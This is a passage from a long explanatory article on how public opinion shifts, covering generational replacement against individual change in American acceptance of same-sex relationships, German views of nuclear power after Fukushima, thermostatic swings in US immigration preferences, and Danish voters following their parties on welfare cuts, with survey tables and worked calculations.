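| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Before 1991 acceptance barely rose. Cohort replacement was pushing it up by about a quarter of a point a year, but people within each cohort were becoming less accepting at almost exactly the same rate. After 1991 replacement added between 0.4 and 0.5 points a year, and change within cohorts turned positive, adding 0.9 points a year and then 1.3. Firebaugh had found a similar contrast in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988, where replacement contributed steadily and individual change was erratic from one survey to the next. This is to be expected, because deaths and eighteenth birthdays come at a fairly even pace and the events that change adults'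 minds do not.

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total, because the equation fits straight lines to all the surveys in a period, while the total is the difference between the first and last surveys. The gap is largest for 1973 to 1991, where the parts sum to 0.2 points and the total is 3.5. The 1973 reading was the lowest in the whole series, so the rise from it looks larger than the general drift of those years. The results also depend on the choice of periods, and Kranjac and Wagmiller concede that any cut points are arbitrary. They chose theirs to separate the years before a national argument about same-sex marriage, the years of that argument, and the years in which Massachusetts, then other states, and finally the Supreme Court legalized it.

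Other versions of the analysis change the proportions somewhat. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four answers instead of treating everything short of "not wrong at all" as disapproval, replacement's share of the whole change rose from 37 to 45 percent. When they adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the replacement effect for the full period fell by almost half, while intracohort change hardly moved. So much of the difference between newer and older cohorts is associated with these characteristics. Replacement still contributed to the shift, because the newcomers did differ from the people they replaced, and the adjustment offers some clues as to how.

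### Why age, period and cohort cannot all be separated

People born in 1940 became less accepting between 1973 and 1991. This may have been a period effect, meaning the times affected everybody, or an age effect, meaning people changed as they got older. A cohort effect is a lasting effect of having been born at a certain time. No survey can measure all three separately, because age is always survey year minus birth year.

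Let a be the effect of being one year older, p the effect on everybody of one more calendar year, and c the effect of being born one year later. Then

support = a × age + p × year + c × birth year = (a + p) × year + (c − a) × birth year.

Survey data can be used to estimate a + p and c − a, which are Firebaugh's m and n, but not a, p and c separately, because adding any number to both a and c while subtracting it from p leaves every prediction the same.

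For 1973 to 1991, a + p is −0.26 points a year and c − a is 0.28, which fits two very different explanations. Perhaps age had no effect, the period made everyone less accepting by 0.26 points a year, and each birth year was 0.28 points more accepting than the last. Or perhaps the period had no effect and people became 0.26 points less accepting with every year of age. In that case c is only 0.02, so generations were practically the same. Young adults were more accepting because they were young, and would become less so as they aged, just as their parents had. Replacement would still be calculated as 4.8 points, but it would not lead to lasting change. More surveys of the same kind would not help, since both explanations predict the same answers from every person in every year.

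Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, start by describing the patterns in the data. They follow the demographer Norman Ryder, who considered separating age, period and cohort effects "a question without an answer" and proposed comparing the paths that cohorts follow as they age. Fosse and Winship turn this into a model that divides those paths into a trend within cohorts, a trend between cohorts, fluctuations common to all cohorts at a given time, and the remaining irregularities. They apply it to how strongly Americans identify with a political party. The plotted paths are hard to read, but they use the model to show that each new cohort is less attached to a party than the one before, and that cohorts grow more attached as they age.

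Fosse and Winship's trend between cohorts compares people at the same age, such as 30-year-olds in 2018 with 30-year-olds in 2002, so it combines the cohort and period effects, c + p. Firebaugh's birth-year coefficient compares people of different ages in the same survey. Fosse and Winship consider a regression on survey year and birth year alone inadequate for Ryder's purpose. Between 2002 and 2018, people born a year later were 0.56 points more accepting of same-sex relationships when compared within the same survey, but 0.56 + 1.31 = 1.87 points more accepting when compared at the same age. Both numbers are correct, but calling both "the generation gap" would confuse readers.

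From there, Fosse and Winship suggest adding assumptions one at a time. Weak assumptions often give bounds, a range of possible values instead of one estimate. If getting older never makes people more accepting of same-sex relationships (a is zero or negative), and being born later never makes them less accepting (c is zero or positive), then p must lie between m and m + n. This puts the effect of the times between −0.26 and 0.02 points a year for 1973 to 1991, and between 1.31 and 1.87 for 2002 to 2018. On these assumptions, the effect was much larger in the later period, though its exact size is unknown.

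A different assumption gives a similar answer. If aging affected people the same way in both periods, a cancels out when we subtract one period's sum from the other's, and p rose by 1.31 + 0.26 = 1.57 points a year. Aging could explain the reversal only if growing older made Americans less tolerant before 1991 and more tolerant afterwards.

### Following the same people

Panels offer a more direct check on whether individuals changed. To test lasting updating against settled dispositions in the General Social Survey's panels from 2006 to 2014, Kiley and Vaisey used an equation that predicts a person's third answer from the earlier two:

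third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

When people's views are settled, their two earlier answers count equally and φ is 0.5, while lasting changes of mind move φ toward 1. The other number, β, measures how predictable the answers are overall.

Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Out of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second round than in the first. If all these switches had been slips or passing moods, about half, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer in the third round. In fact, 147 did. The extra 18 people, under 1 percent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question, which ranked above three-quarters of the others on φ. On 75 of the 183 items, they found no sign of lasting change.

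Gay rights stood out because all six items on the subject showed lasting updating, and the ones on gay marriage and on civil liberties for gay people had the highest φ in their categories. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this, because Democratic leaders, including President Obama, came out for gay marriage during those years and some Republican leaders began to follow. Public support for legalizing marijuana also rose considerably in the same period, but the panels contain only weak evidence of updating on that issue, which suggests that generational replacement accounted for most of the change.

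The individual change these panels imply, though small, could be enough to account for a social transformation. No item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of the sample over two years, but an intracohort rise of 1.3 points a year requires only a net 2.6 percent of people to change sides in that time, and it adds up to 21 points over 16 years. The result for gay rights is good evidence that lasting individual change took place, but poor evidence of its size. The panel test misses any push that moves everyone equally, and it can understate lasting change because mistakes in recording or understanding answers pull φ toward 0.5. However, a few people making large changes can raise φ even when most people have not changed.

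Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found that cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, accounts for more of the change in opinion on topics that are hard to discuss. They used the World Values Survey, which has asked similar questions in many countries since 1981. To rate the topics, they asked 802 people in the eight countries they studied how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. The effect was not large, but it was in the same direction in every country. They suggest that such topics may lie close to the core of a person's outlook, or that people who seldom hear what others think have little reason to reconsider. Opinion on homosexuality had changed more consistently across the eight countries than opinion on any other topic, and they class it among the topics where opinion changed mainly through replacement.

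The disagreement comes largely from what Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey measured. They fitted one model that predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone and another that also lets each cohort's average change over time. Their statistic, τ, is the variance explained by the simple model divided by the variance explained by the fuller one. For American views of homosexuality it is about 0.67. This does not mean that replacement produced 67 percent of the rise, because cohorts that differ in every survey explain a lot of the variation between people, whether or not their replacement moves the average much. In the worked example above, replacement supplied only 6 of the 16 points, or 38 percent, but τ would be 0.91 if both surveys had the same number of respondents. Intracohort change could therefore have produced most of the American rise even with a τ of 0.67, and Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey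 say that it played a considerable role.

The American case also suggests that many people can change their minds about a topic that is hard to discuss, if events force them to talk about it. Kiley and Vaisey think public attention set gay rights apart. Only a few issues can get that much attention at once.

### A speed limit on turnover

Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, calls cohort replacement an inherently slow process, since it has to wait for older generations to die. It is possible to say how slow. Suppose that between two surveys a share r of adults leave the population, the same number of newcomers arrive, and nobody else changes their mind. The people who stay contribute the same to both averages, so

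change in national support = r × (support among newcomers − support among those who left).

The difference in brackets is at most 100 points, when every newcomer is in favor and everyone who left was against. Replacement can therefore move opinion by at most r, so replacing 2 percent of adults can move it by at most 2 points. When more people arrive than leave, the limit is the larger of the two shares.

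The United States has about 265 million adults. Each year about 3 million Americans die, or around 1.1 percent of adults, and a little over 4 million turn 18, or around 1.6 percent. Generational turnover can therefore shift public opinion by at most about 1.6 percentage points a year, or somewhat more when many adults immigrate.

Actual turnover is far below this. Gallup (2025) found that 76 percent of adults under 35 considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 and over. If the gap between people entering the adult population and those dying were also about 19 points, replacement would raise the national figure by roughly 0.3 points a year. That gap is probably wider, so the true figure may be higher. Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimates, which use a different survey and question, range from about 0.3 to 0.5 points a year.

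The limit of 1.6 points a year lets us test, without a regression or birth years, whether replacement explains the rise in acceptance. Acceptance in the General Social Survey rose by 26.6 points between 2002 and 2018, and sixteen years at the limit comes to about 26. Replacement could have produced the rise only if practically every new adult had been accepting and practically everyone who died had not, and neither was close to true. Many people must have changed their minds, or at least their answers, since this test can't show whether they formed a new opinion or became willing to admit an old one.

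Over shorter intervals, sampling error makes it harder to tell whether turnover alone could explain a change. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 16 percent in 1991 to 22 percent in 1993, nearly double the most that turnover could produce in two years. But only about a thousand people were asked the question in each survey, so the margin of error on the difference is at least 3.5 points. The true rise could have been under 3 points, which turnover could produce. An analyst should subtract the margin of error before concluding that a change was too fast for turnover to explain.

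A recent fall in acceptance passes this stricter test. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2022 and 64 percent did in 2023. The margin of error on that 7-point drop is 4 points or a little more, which still leaves a fall of more than 1.6 points. If one odd sample had caused the drop, the figure would have recovered, but it stayed near 64 percent for two years and was 62 percent in May 2026. The direction of the change is further evidence against turnover, because the young adults who joined the population were more accepting than the old people who left it. The ceiling does not depend on the topic, so it also applies to American views of AI and data centers in 2026.

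### Why people in the same cohort changed

The formulas and the speed limit cannot explain why opinion within cohorts shifted by 21 points. Kranjac and Wagmiller list three developments from the same period that could have contributed. Public argument moved from religion and morality toward civil rights and equality. More gay and lesbian people came out, so more Americans knew they had a gay friend, relative or colleague. And states began to legalize same-sex marriage, which residents may have taken as a sign that disapproval was no longer the norm. Kiley and Vaisey add that party leaders changed their positions. These possible causes include new information, elite cues and social pressure, all of which should shift opinion among people of every age.

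There is some evidence for each of these causes. Experiments have found that people accept gay rights more readily when they hear an argument that the matter is not inherently religious. People who have more contact with gay people tend to be more accepting, though gay people may also be more likely to come out to those who already accept them. Residents of states that legalized same-sex unions were more likely to become more accepting than less accepting. But Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite a study that found hostility rose after federal legalization in states that had not passed such laws themselves. They state that their own data cannot isolate any of these causes. Acceptance grew faster after Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage, but so did the other trends that might explain it.

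The part of the shift that comes from generational turnover also needs explaining. Young adults grew up with openly gay classmates and television characters, and some of what changed their elders' minds presumably shaped their views too. A single cause, such as more people coming out, can therefore both change older people's minds and make new generations more tolerant.

Generational turnover and changed minds can also influence each other, but the split treats them as separate. As Keskintürk notes, it assumes that the average view in one group does not depend on the size of another. If a grandmother becomes more accepting because her grandchildren are, her change counts as intracohort, though it would not have happened without the new generation. The total change that depended on replacement could therefore be much larger than the 17.4 points Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute to it.

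The decline since 2022, most of it among Republicans, raises the same difficulty. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35 percent, compared with 8 points among independents and no meaningful change among Democrats. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programs at the time, and this is the pattern one would expect if Republicans were taking cues from those leaders. But acceptance among Republicans would also fall if those who favor gay rights stopped calling themselves Republicans, even if nobody changed their mind about same-sex relationships.

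Observers disagree about which generation's views changed. In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) respond to a claim by the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel that anti-gay bias rose by around 10 percent in four years, with the largest increase among the youngest adults. They argue that polls do not show young people abandoning gay rights. Young women are very supportive, and men born in the 2000s hold much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s.

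The researchers' explanation is that the public came to see gay and lesbian people as already influential, especially under President Biden, and so felt less need for further action. The share of Americans who said the country should do more to ensure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from half in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025. That would be close to a thermostatic response. It explains why people would want less new policy better than it explains why they would call same-sex relationships immoral, since someone who wants no further laws may approve of gay couples as much as ever.

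## Nuclear power after Fukushima and US immigration opinion since 2024: responses to events and to policy

Sorting survey answers by year of birth can show that people changed their minds, but not why. The cause is easier to find when a sudden event occurs while a survey is under way. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the sea walls of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and three of its reactors melted down. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) cites polls showing that three days after the earthquake, 71 percent of Germans wanted their country to give up nuclear power, up from 62 percent the previous August.

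Poll answers can also change without anyone being persuaded. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 percent in June 2024 to 30 percent a year later. In between, the country changed presidents and illegal border crossings dropped sharply. Many people who had asked for less immigration may have changed their answers because they felt they were getting it.

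### Comparing answers from before and after an event

A large survey takes weeks or months to complete. If something unexpected happens partway through, the answers already collected show roughly what later respondents would have said without it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández set out the rules for this kind of study in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. In the simplest version, researchers estimate the event's effect by subtracting the average answer before it from the average answer after it.

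The subtraction gives the right result only if the interview date affects people's answers solely through the event, which Muñoz and colleagues call excludability. This assumption fails if something else happens at the same time, if opinion was already drifting, or if somebody timed the event, as when a newspaper holds back a scandal until it will do the most damage. People who answer late must also be like those who answer early, an assumption called ignorability. In practice they often differ, because interviewers reach retired people at home in the first week and busy people on the sixth attempt. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed significantly later in 18 of 21 countries.

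Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the terrorist attack that killed twelve people at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on January 7, 2015. The European Social Survey was interviewing people in France at the time. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who answered after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied with the government than those who answered before. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Most of these differences shrank when the researchers kept only the 20 days on either side of the attack, which reduced the sample from 1,867 people to 310. After they reweighted the two groups to match and adjusted for region, the estimate was 1.07 points, so the differences between the groups had not produced the result.

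Researchers can also run the same analysis on an earlier date, when nothing happened, and see whether it still finds an "effect". They can repeat the comparison on the same dates in another year, in a country the event did not affect, or on a question it should not influence. Many researchers skip such checks. Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 compared the makeup of the two groups, but only 11 looked for an existing trend and 8 examined who had refused to answer.

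An event may also change what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, treat this as a separate source of error. They note that asking the same people before and after an event removes differences between the groups being compared, but people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

Even a sound estimate of one event's effect may not apply to similar events. One study found that Italians became much more favorable to immigration after a shipwreck killed migrants off Lampedusa in 2013, but it had fewer than 250 respondents. *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths* (2025) repeated the analysis for 15 later shipwrecks, using 101,940 responses. Only one shipwreck had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was less than a quarter the size of the original.

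### What changed in Germany, and for how long

Goebel and colleagues used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. About half of its 2011 interviews took place before the Fukushima accident and half after. The researchers used interviews from earlier years to subtract the usual differences between early and late respondents. If late respondents are normally 2 points more worried than early ones, and in 2011 the gap is 8 points, the accident accounts for the other 6.

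They found that the share of Germans who were very concerned about the environment rose by about 20 percent, from around 30 percent to around 36 percent. More people also described themselves as very averse to risk. After the government passed a law to close all of Germany's reactors, concern fell by about as much as it had risen, especially among women, Green Party supporters and people living near the oldest reactors. Richter, Steenbeck and Wilhelm (2013), in *Nuclear accidents and policy. Notes on public perception*, found in the same panel that fewer people were very worried about nuclear plant safety after the decision.

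Germans were almost as opposed to nuclear power in late summer 2011 as they had been just after the accident, even though their worry had subsided. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, analyzed online surveys that used a scale from −5 (shut down every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The average was −1.02 in mid-2010, −2.24 in the week after the accident and −2.08 in August and September 2011. The table shows the averages for each party's supporters. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Free Democrats (FDP) formed the governing coalition.

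| Party supported | June–July 2010 | March 2011 | Aug–Sept 2011 | Change by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 1.46 | −1.34 | −1.03 | −2.80 |
| FDP | 1.10 | −0.07 | −0.69 | −1.17 |
| Social Democrats | −1.95 | −3.06 | −2.71 | −1.11 |
| Greens | −3.10 | −3.88 | −3.52 | −0.78 |
| The Left | −1.72 | −1.75 | −2.56 | −0.03 |
| None | −0.62 | −2.16 | −1.57 | −1.54 |

These surveys were months apart and questioned different people each time, so the accident may not have caused the whole change. The national average had already fallen from 0.02 in the spring of 2009 to −1.02 in mid-2010, or about 0.07 points a month. At that pace it would have reached roughly −1.65 by March 2011 without any accident, so the earlier trend could explain about half of the fall. Christian Democrats are a better test because their average had hardly moved over the same period, going from 1.72 to 1.46. Their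 later drop of 2.80 points is far too large for the earlier trend to explain, although the March survey included only 92 of them.

Telephone polls show an even larger change, but the figures from before and after the accident are not strictly comparable because the pollsters changed the question. In 2009 and 2010, up to 40 percent of voters wanted to go on using nuclear power, but after the accident only about 10 percent did. Before Fukushima, the pollsters offered a choice between keeping to an old plan for closing the plants and continuing to use them. Afterward, they added a third option, closing the plants as fast as possible.

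### The accident or the chancellor

The German government reversed its policy almost immediately. In October 2010 it had abandoned a plan to phase out nuclear power. On March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a safety review of all 17 reactors and the temporary shutdown of the oldest. By the end of May it had proposed closing every plant by 2022. Germans therefore received news of the disaster and a cue from their leaders at nearly the same time.

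Muñoz and colleagues call such reactions collateral events and advise treating the estimate as the combined effect of the event and everything it set off. Only interviews from the first three days could isolate the accident's effect, and there were too few of them. The German panel completed about 80 interviews on the day of the accident. At that rate, three days would yield 240 people, and comparing them with 240 from before the accident would give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 6-point rise in concern.

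The party figures help somewhat in judging whether Germans merely followed Merkel. If they had, the change should appear mainly among supporters of the government, much as Danish voters followed their party on welfare reform in 2010 and 2011. Christian Democrats did move furthest, but Social Democrats and people with no party also moved by more than a point, even though they had little faith in the chancellor's change of position. In May 2011, 72 percent of voters thought the new policy was not credible. About 60 percent of CDU/CSU supporters believed in it, compared with around 12 percent of opposition supporters.

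Christian Democratic supporters also seem to have changed their views before their party did. Meyer and Schoen asked people for their own position and where they thought each party stood, then measured the distance between the two. For CDU/CSU supporters, the average distance from the party rose from 1.74 points in mid-2010 to 2.46 in March 2011, then fell to 2.10 by early summer. If these supporters had only been copying their leaders, they would not have moved away from them first. The leaders' cue may still have kept them from returning to their earlier views.

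Voters probably influenced leaders too. Meyer and Schoen estimate that 9 to 14 percent of the CDU/CSU's core supporters would have stopped backing it if it had continued to favor nuclear power. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her mind about the risks. Either way, she would not have reversed course that spring without the accident, so the accident's full effect on public opinion includes any effect of her reversal.

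Evidence from other countries should make it possible to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of German politicians, who have little influence there. Goebel and colleagues found that the Swiss placed more value on protecting the environment after the accident, which shows that people could respond without a cue from Merkel. But the Swiss interviews after the accident began in September 2011, by which time Switzerland had also decided to phase out nuclear power. In Switzerland and Britain, support for green parties rose only among people living near reactors. That fits a response to perceived danger, since a national leader's message would have reached people everywhere.

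The comparison is also weaker than it looks because people in each country heard a different amount about the accident. Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Richard Lemke compared newspapers and television news in Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain and found very large differences in the amount of coverage, according to the European Journalism Observatory. If Germans reacted more strongly than the British, the reason could be Merkel, the news coverage, or Germany's decades of argument over nuclear power.

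### How people should respond to the same news

Germany has almost no risk of tsunamis, so it may seem irrational for Germans to have changed their minds. But the Fukushima plant had met its regulatory requirements, and its failure was evidence about how far anyone could trust such requirements. Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

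Suppose a meltdown in a rich, well-regulated country is four times as likely if reactors in such countries are dangerous as if they are not. Karin, who likes nuclear power, starts out 20 percent sure that they are dangerous. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A meltdown multiplies them by four, to 1, so she becomes 50 percent sure. Jonas starts at 60 percent, so his odds go from 1.5 to 6, and he ends at 86 percent. Ute, a lifelong opponent, starts at 95 percent and ends at 99. The meltdown multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, but their confidence rises by 30, 26 and 4 percentage points.

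In survey experiments described in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock tested for parallel updating, in which opposing groups move in the same direction after news. He randomly chose which participants received a piece of political information. Supporters and opponents of a policy both shifted toward the information by small, similar amounts, but they still disagreed. Some of the change remained detectable days later.

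The German shift does not match this pattern exactly, since Christian Democrats moved more than three times as far as Greens, but Greens had little room left before the end of the scale at −5. Christian Democrats moved 43 percent of their remaining distance to that point, Greens 41 percent, Social Democrats 36 percent and people with no party 35 percent. That is what one would expect if most people averaged their old view with the same alarming news, giving each about the same weight. Supporters of The Left barely moved in March, and the figure for the Free Democrats, 19 percent, comes from only 14 people.

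When the opinions of different groups move in parallel, that is evidence that people are responding to information, but groups can also diverge when everyone is reasoning correctly. Suppose two people who both follow Bayes' rule are each 50 percent sure that a reactor is dangerous, and its owner publishes a report calling it safe. One trusts the company and thinks the report is twice as likely if the reactor is safe, so her confidence that it is dangerous falls to 33 percent. The other thinks companies publish reassuring reports mainly when they have something to hide. He considers the report twice as likely if the reactor is dangerous, so his confidence that it is dangerous rises to 67 percent.

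Meyer and Schoen explain the disagreement over Merkel's credibility by motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's side. But a Green voter who had seen the government extend the reactors' lives five months earlier had good reason to doubt her. Survey averages cannot show which explanation is right. Parallel movement in opinion does not show that the information was true either, since a public can move together on a false claim, as many Americans did before the invasion of Iraq.

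### The fall in demand for less immigration

Gallup asks Americans whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased." Its *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026) confirms the fall from 55 to 30 percent and shows that it has lasted at least a year.

| Summer of | Decreased (%) | Present level (%) | Increased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 | 36 | 34 |
| 2021 | 31 | 35 | 33 |
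| 2022 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| 2023 | 41 | 31 | 26 |
| 2024 | 55 | 25 | 16 |
| 2025 | 30 | 38 | 26 |
| 2026 | 29 | 35 | 31 |

A 25-point fall in one year is about fifteen times as much as generational turnover could produce. A change in who answered is also unlikely to explain it, because the fall occurred within every party. Between 2024 and 2025 the share wanting less immigration dropped from 88 to 48 percent among Republicans, from 51 to 30 among independents and from 28 to 16 among Democrats. If the three groups were equally large, Republicans would account for a little over half of the national change. Stanford University's *Legal Immigration* reports that only 23 percent wanted legal immigration decreased in a separate September 2025 survey that asked specifically about it, so the low figure does not depend on Gallup's wording.

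Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president from January 2021 to January 2025, and Donald Trump, a Republican, held office before and after. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose under Biden, while illegal border crossings surged, and fell sharply within months of Trump's return. It had also fallen during Trump's first term, from 38 percent in the summer of 2016 to 28 percent in 2020.

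### Wanting more or less of something

Gallup's question asks people to compare what they want with what they have. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed the thermostatic model of such answers. In symbols, it is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of a policy that a person wants, P is the current level, and R is the preference she states. When R is positive she asks for more, and when it is negative she asks for less.

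Suppose a woman thinks the country should admit about 1 million immigrants a year. In 2024 she believes 2.5 million are arriving, so R is −1.5 million and she tells Gallup that immigration should decrease. In 2025 she believes the number has fallen to 1 million, so R is zero and she says immigration should stay at its present level. If she later hears that only 600,000 are coming, she will say it should increase. Her answer changes each time, though her preferred level stays the same. Since few people know the true numbers, their answers depend on the level they think is current.

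The same can happen to a whole country. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues imagine a policy scale from 0 (the most government activity) to 100 (the least). Democratic presidents set policy at 30 and Republican presidents at 70. A third of citizens want something to the left of 30, a third want something in between, and a third want something to the right of 70. Under a Democrat, only the left-hand third says government should do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third joins them, and support for more government rises from 33 to 67 percent. It falls back to 33 when the Democrats return. A newspaper could report two large shifts in public opinion even though no citizen had changed position.

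### Where the thermostat fails

Coggins and colleagues tested the model on 21 issues on which the parties regularly disagree, such as taxes, health care and the size of government, using American survey data from about 1950 to 2010. For each issue, they calculated the average yearly change in opinion, counting movement away from the president's party as negative. The average was negative on 20 issues, as the model predicts, though only about half of those results were statistically significant. The exception was trade unions, where the average was close to zero.

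The model failed on ten issues that only occasionally divide the parties, including education, Social Security, crime and space exploration. Only four of the ten had negative results, none of them significant. This makes sense if both parties do much the same thing in office, because P then stays about where it was and people have nothing to correct. Coggins and colleagues' finding conflicts with the argument by Wlezien and his coauthor Stuart Soroka that the thermostat works on any issue the public considers important. Social Security and crime are important to Americans, but opinion on them did not respond to a change of president.

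It also failed on equal rights for Black people, women and gay people. Support for equal rights for each group rose over the decades under presidents of both parties, and did not regularly reverse when the president's party changed. P* itself moved on these issues as younger generations replaced older ones and individuals changed their minds. Question wording cannot explain the failure, because many of the questions about equality also asked whether government should do more or less.

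These results have two weaknesses. The researchers sorted the issues into types by their own judgment, though they did not base the sorting on the results. They also used the president's party as a stand-in for policy, so they cannot tell whether people were responding to what the government did or to what people assumed it was doing. They suspect that people often respond to their assumptions. The main feature of Barack Obama's health care law, a requirement to buy insurance, came from a conservative research organization, yet the public saw the law as decidedly liberal because a Democratic president had proposed it.

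Immigration was not among the issues they tested, and the recent fall is unusually large for a thermostatic response. On most of the 21 partisan issues, opinion moved away from the president's party by less than 1 point in an average year. Those averages cover half a century, and opinion moved much more in some years, but a 25-point swing suggests people were reacting to something more visible than a change of party, such as news from the border.

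### Whether Americans wanted something different

Republicans provide the best evidence that P changed and P* did not. In 2026, only 48 percent of them wanted immigration decreased, but 80 percent still favored deporting every immigrant living in the country illegally, and 90 percent favored hiring significantly more Border Patrol agents. AP-NORC's *Trump's approval on immigration remains steady* (2026) found that 81 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of immigration. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* (2026) suggests that some Republicans softened their position because they felt the government was now addressing the problem.

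That feeling may have come from an elite cue. Republicans who heard the president say the border was secure may have lowered their estimate of P without any other information. Elite cues usually influence what people want, but this one would have changed what people thought they already had. To separate the effect of the cue from that of the fall in crossings, a survey would have to compare Republicans who knew about the fall with those who had only heard the president's message.

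Other answers are harder to reconcile with fixed preferences. Gallup also asks whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country, without mentioning the current level. The share answering "a good thing" rose from 64 percent in 2024 to a record 79 percent in 2025, then fell to 73 percent in 2026. Among Republicans it rose 25 points and then fell 14. Perhaps some people came to value immigration more. Or perhaps they answer a general question according to how satisfied they are with things at the moment, in which case their answers are less absolute than the wording implies.

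Support for deporting all immigrants without legal status fell from 47 to 38 percent between 2024 and 2025, with most of the drop among independents and Democrats. In 2024 mass deportation was a campaign promise, and by 2025 the government was attempting it. Some people may have wanted a few more deportations and then got more than they wanted, which would be a thermostatic response. Others may have learned what the policy involved and decided they had been wrong to support it, which would be a change in P* caused by new information.

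The most direct way to tell these apart would be to ask the same people every year how many immigrants they want the country to admit and how many they think it admits now. The difference between the two answers is R. Many people would only be guessing, but even rough guesses would show whether their preferences or their beliefs about current admissions had changed more.

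## Danish welfare reform in 2010 and 2011: voters who followed their party

In Germany after Fukushima and in the United States after Trump's return, voters heard from their leaders at about the same time as they heard the news, so it is hard to say which changed their opinions. The two influences are easier to separate in Denmark, where the governing parties reversed their positions twice in just over seven months on well-known welfare benefits. No sudden disaster prompted the reversals, and researchers had already asked a panel of voters about both benefits.

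### Two reversals and a panel

In early 2010 an unemployed Dane could draw benefits for up to four years. The government, a coalition of the Liberal Party and the Conservatives, had repeatedly denied any plan to cut them, and the savings package it presented on May 19 did not change them. Six days later it published a deal to cut the limit to two years, made with the Danish People's Party, an anti-immigration party that usually supported the government. The government also reversed itself on *efterløn*, a popular scheme that paid people to retire early. Ministers had said many times that they would not change it, but Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed abolishing it in his New Year's address on January 1, 2011. The Social Democrats and the parties to their left opposed both cuts.

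The political scientist Rune Slothuus had guessed after the financial crisis that budget deficits would push parties into proposals of this kind. He and his colleagues therefore asked people about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. They surveyed 2,902 people online in February 2010 and contacted them again around the start of April, in June (two weeks after the benefits deal), in January 2011 (four days after the speech), and in June and November 2011. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) analyzes five rounds. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each cut, using figures from *Politiske partier som opinionsledere* (Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev, 2012), which covers six rounds and the 1,024 people who answered all of them.

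| Party supported in February 2010 | Shorter benefits: April 2010 | June 2010 | Nov. 2011 | Less early retirement: June 2010 | Jan. 2011 | Nov. 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and Conservatives | 57 | 74 | 74 | 67 | 84 | 79 |
| Danish People's Party | 38 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 51 | 44 |
| Social Democrats and left | 14 | 15 | 15 | 34 | 29 | 30 |
| Social Liberals | 40 | 52 | 46 | 88 | 83 | 77 |

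Support for shorter benefits among the governing parties' voters did not change between February and April. It then rose 17 points, while support on the left rose 1 point. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reversal, the reversal accounts for the 16-point difference. Slothuus and Bisgaard compared supporters of the parties that switched with similar people whose parties had not changed position, and estimated an effect of around 15 points on both issues. For unemployment benefits, the interviews before and after the reversal were less than two months apart.

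In April, 43 percent of the governing parties' voters did not agree with shorter benefits, so the 17-point rise in support means that about two in five of them came to agree. Some had been neutral, but Slothuus and Bisgaard found that the parties also turned opponents of the cuts into supporters. Most of the increase remained in November 2011, after the government had lost an election, although by then the benefits question described the two-year limit that parliament had passed.

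The Conservatives had signaled for years that they wanted to cut both schemes, so the Liberals' reversals were sharper. Liberal voters also moved further than Conservative voters, by 18 points versus 14 on benefits and 21 versus 11 on early retirement.

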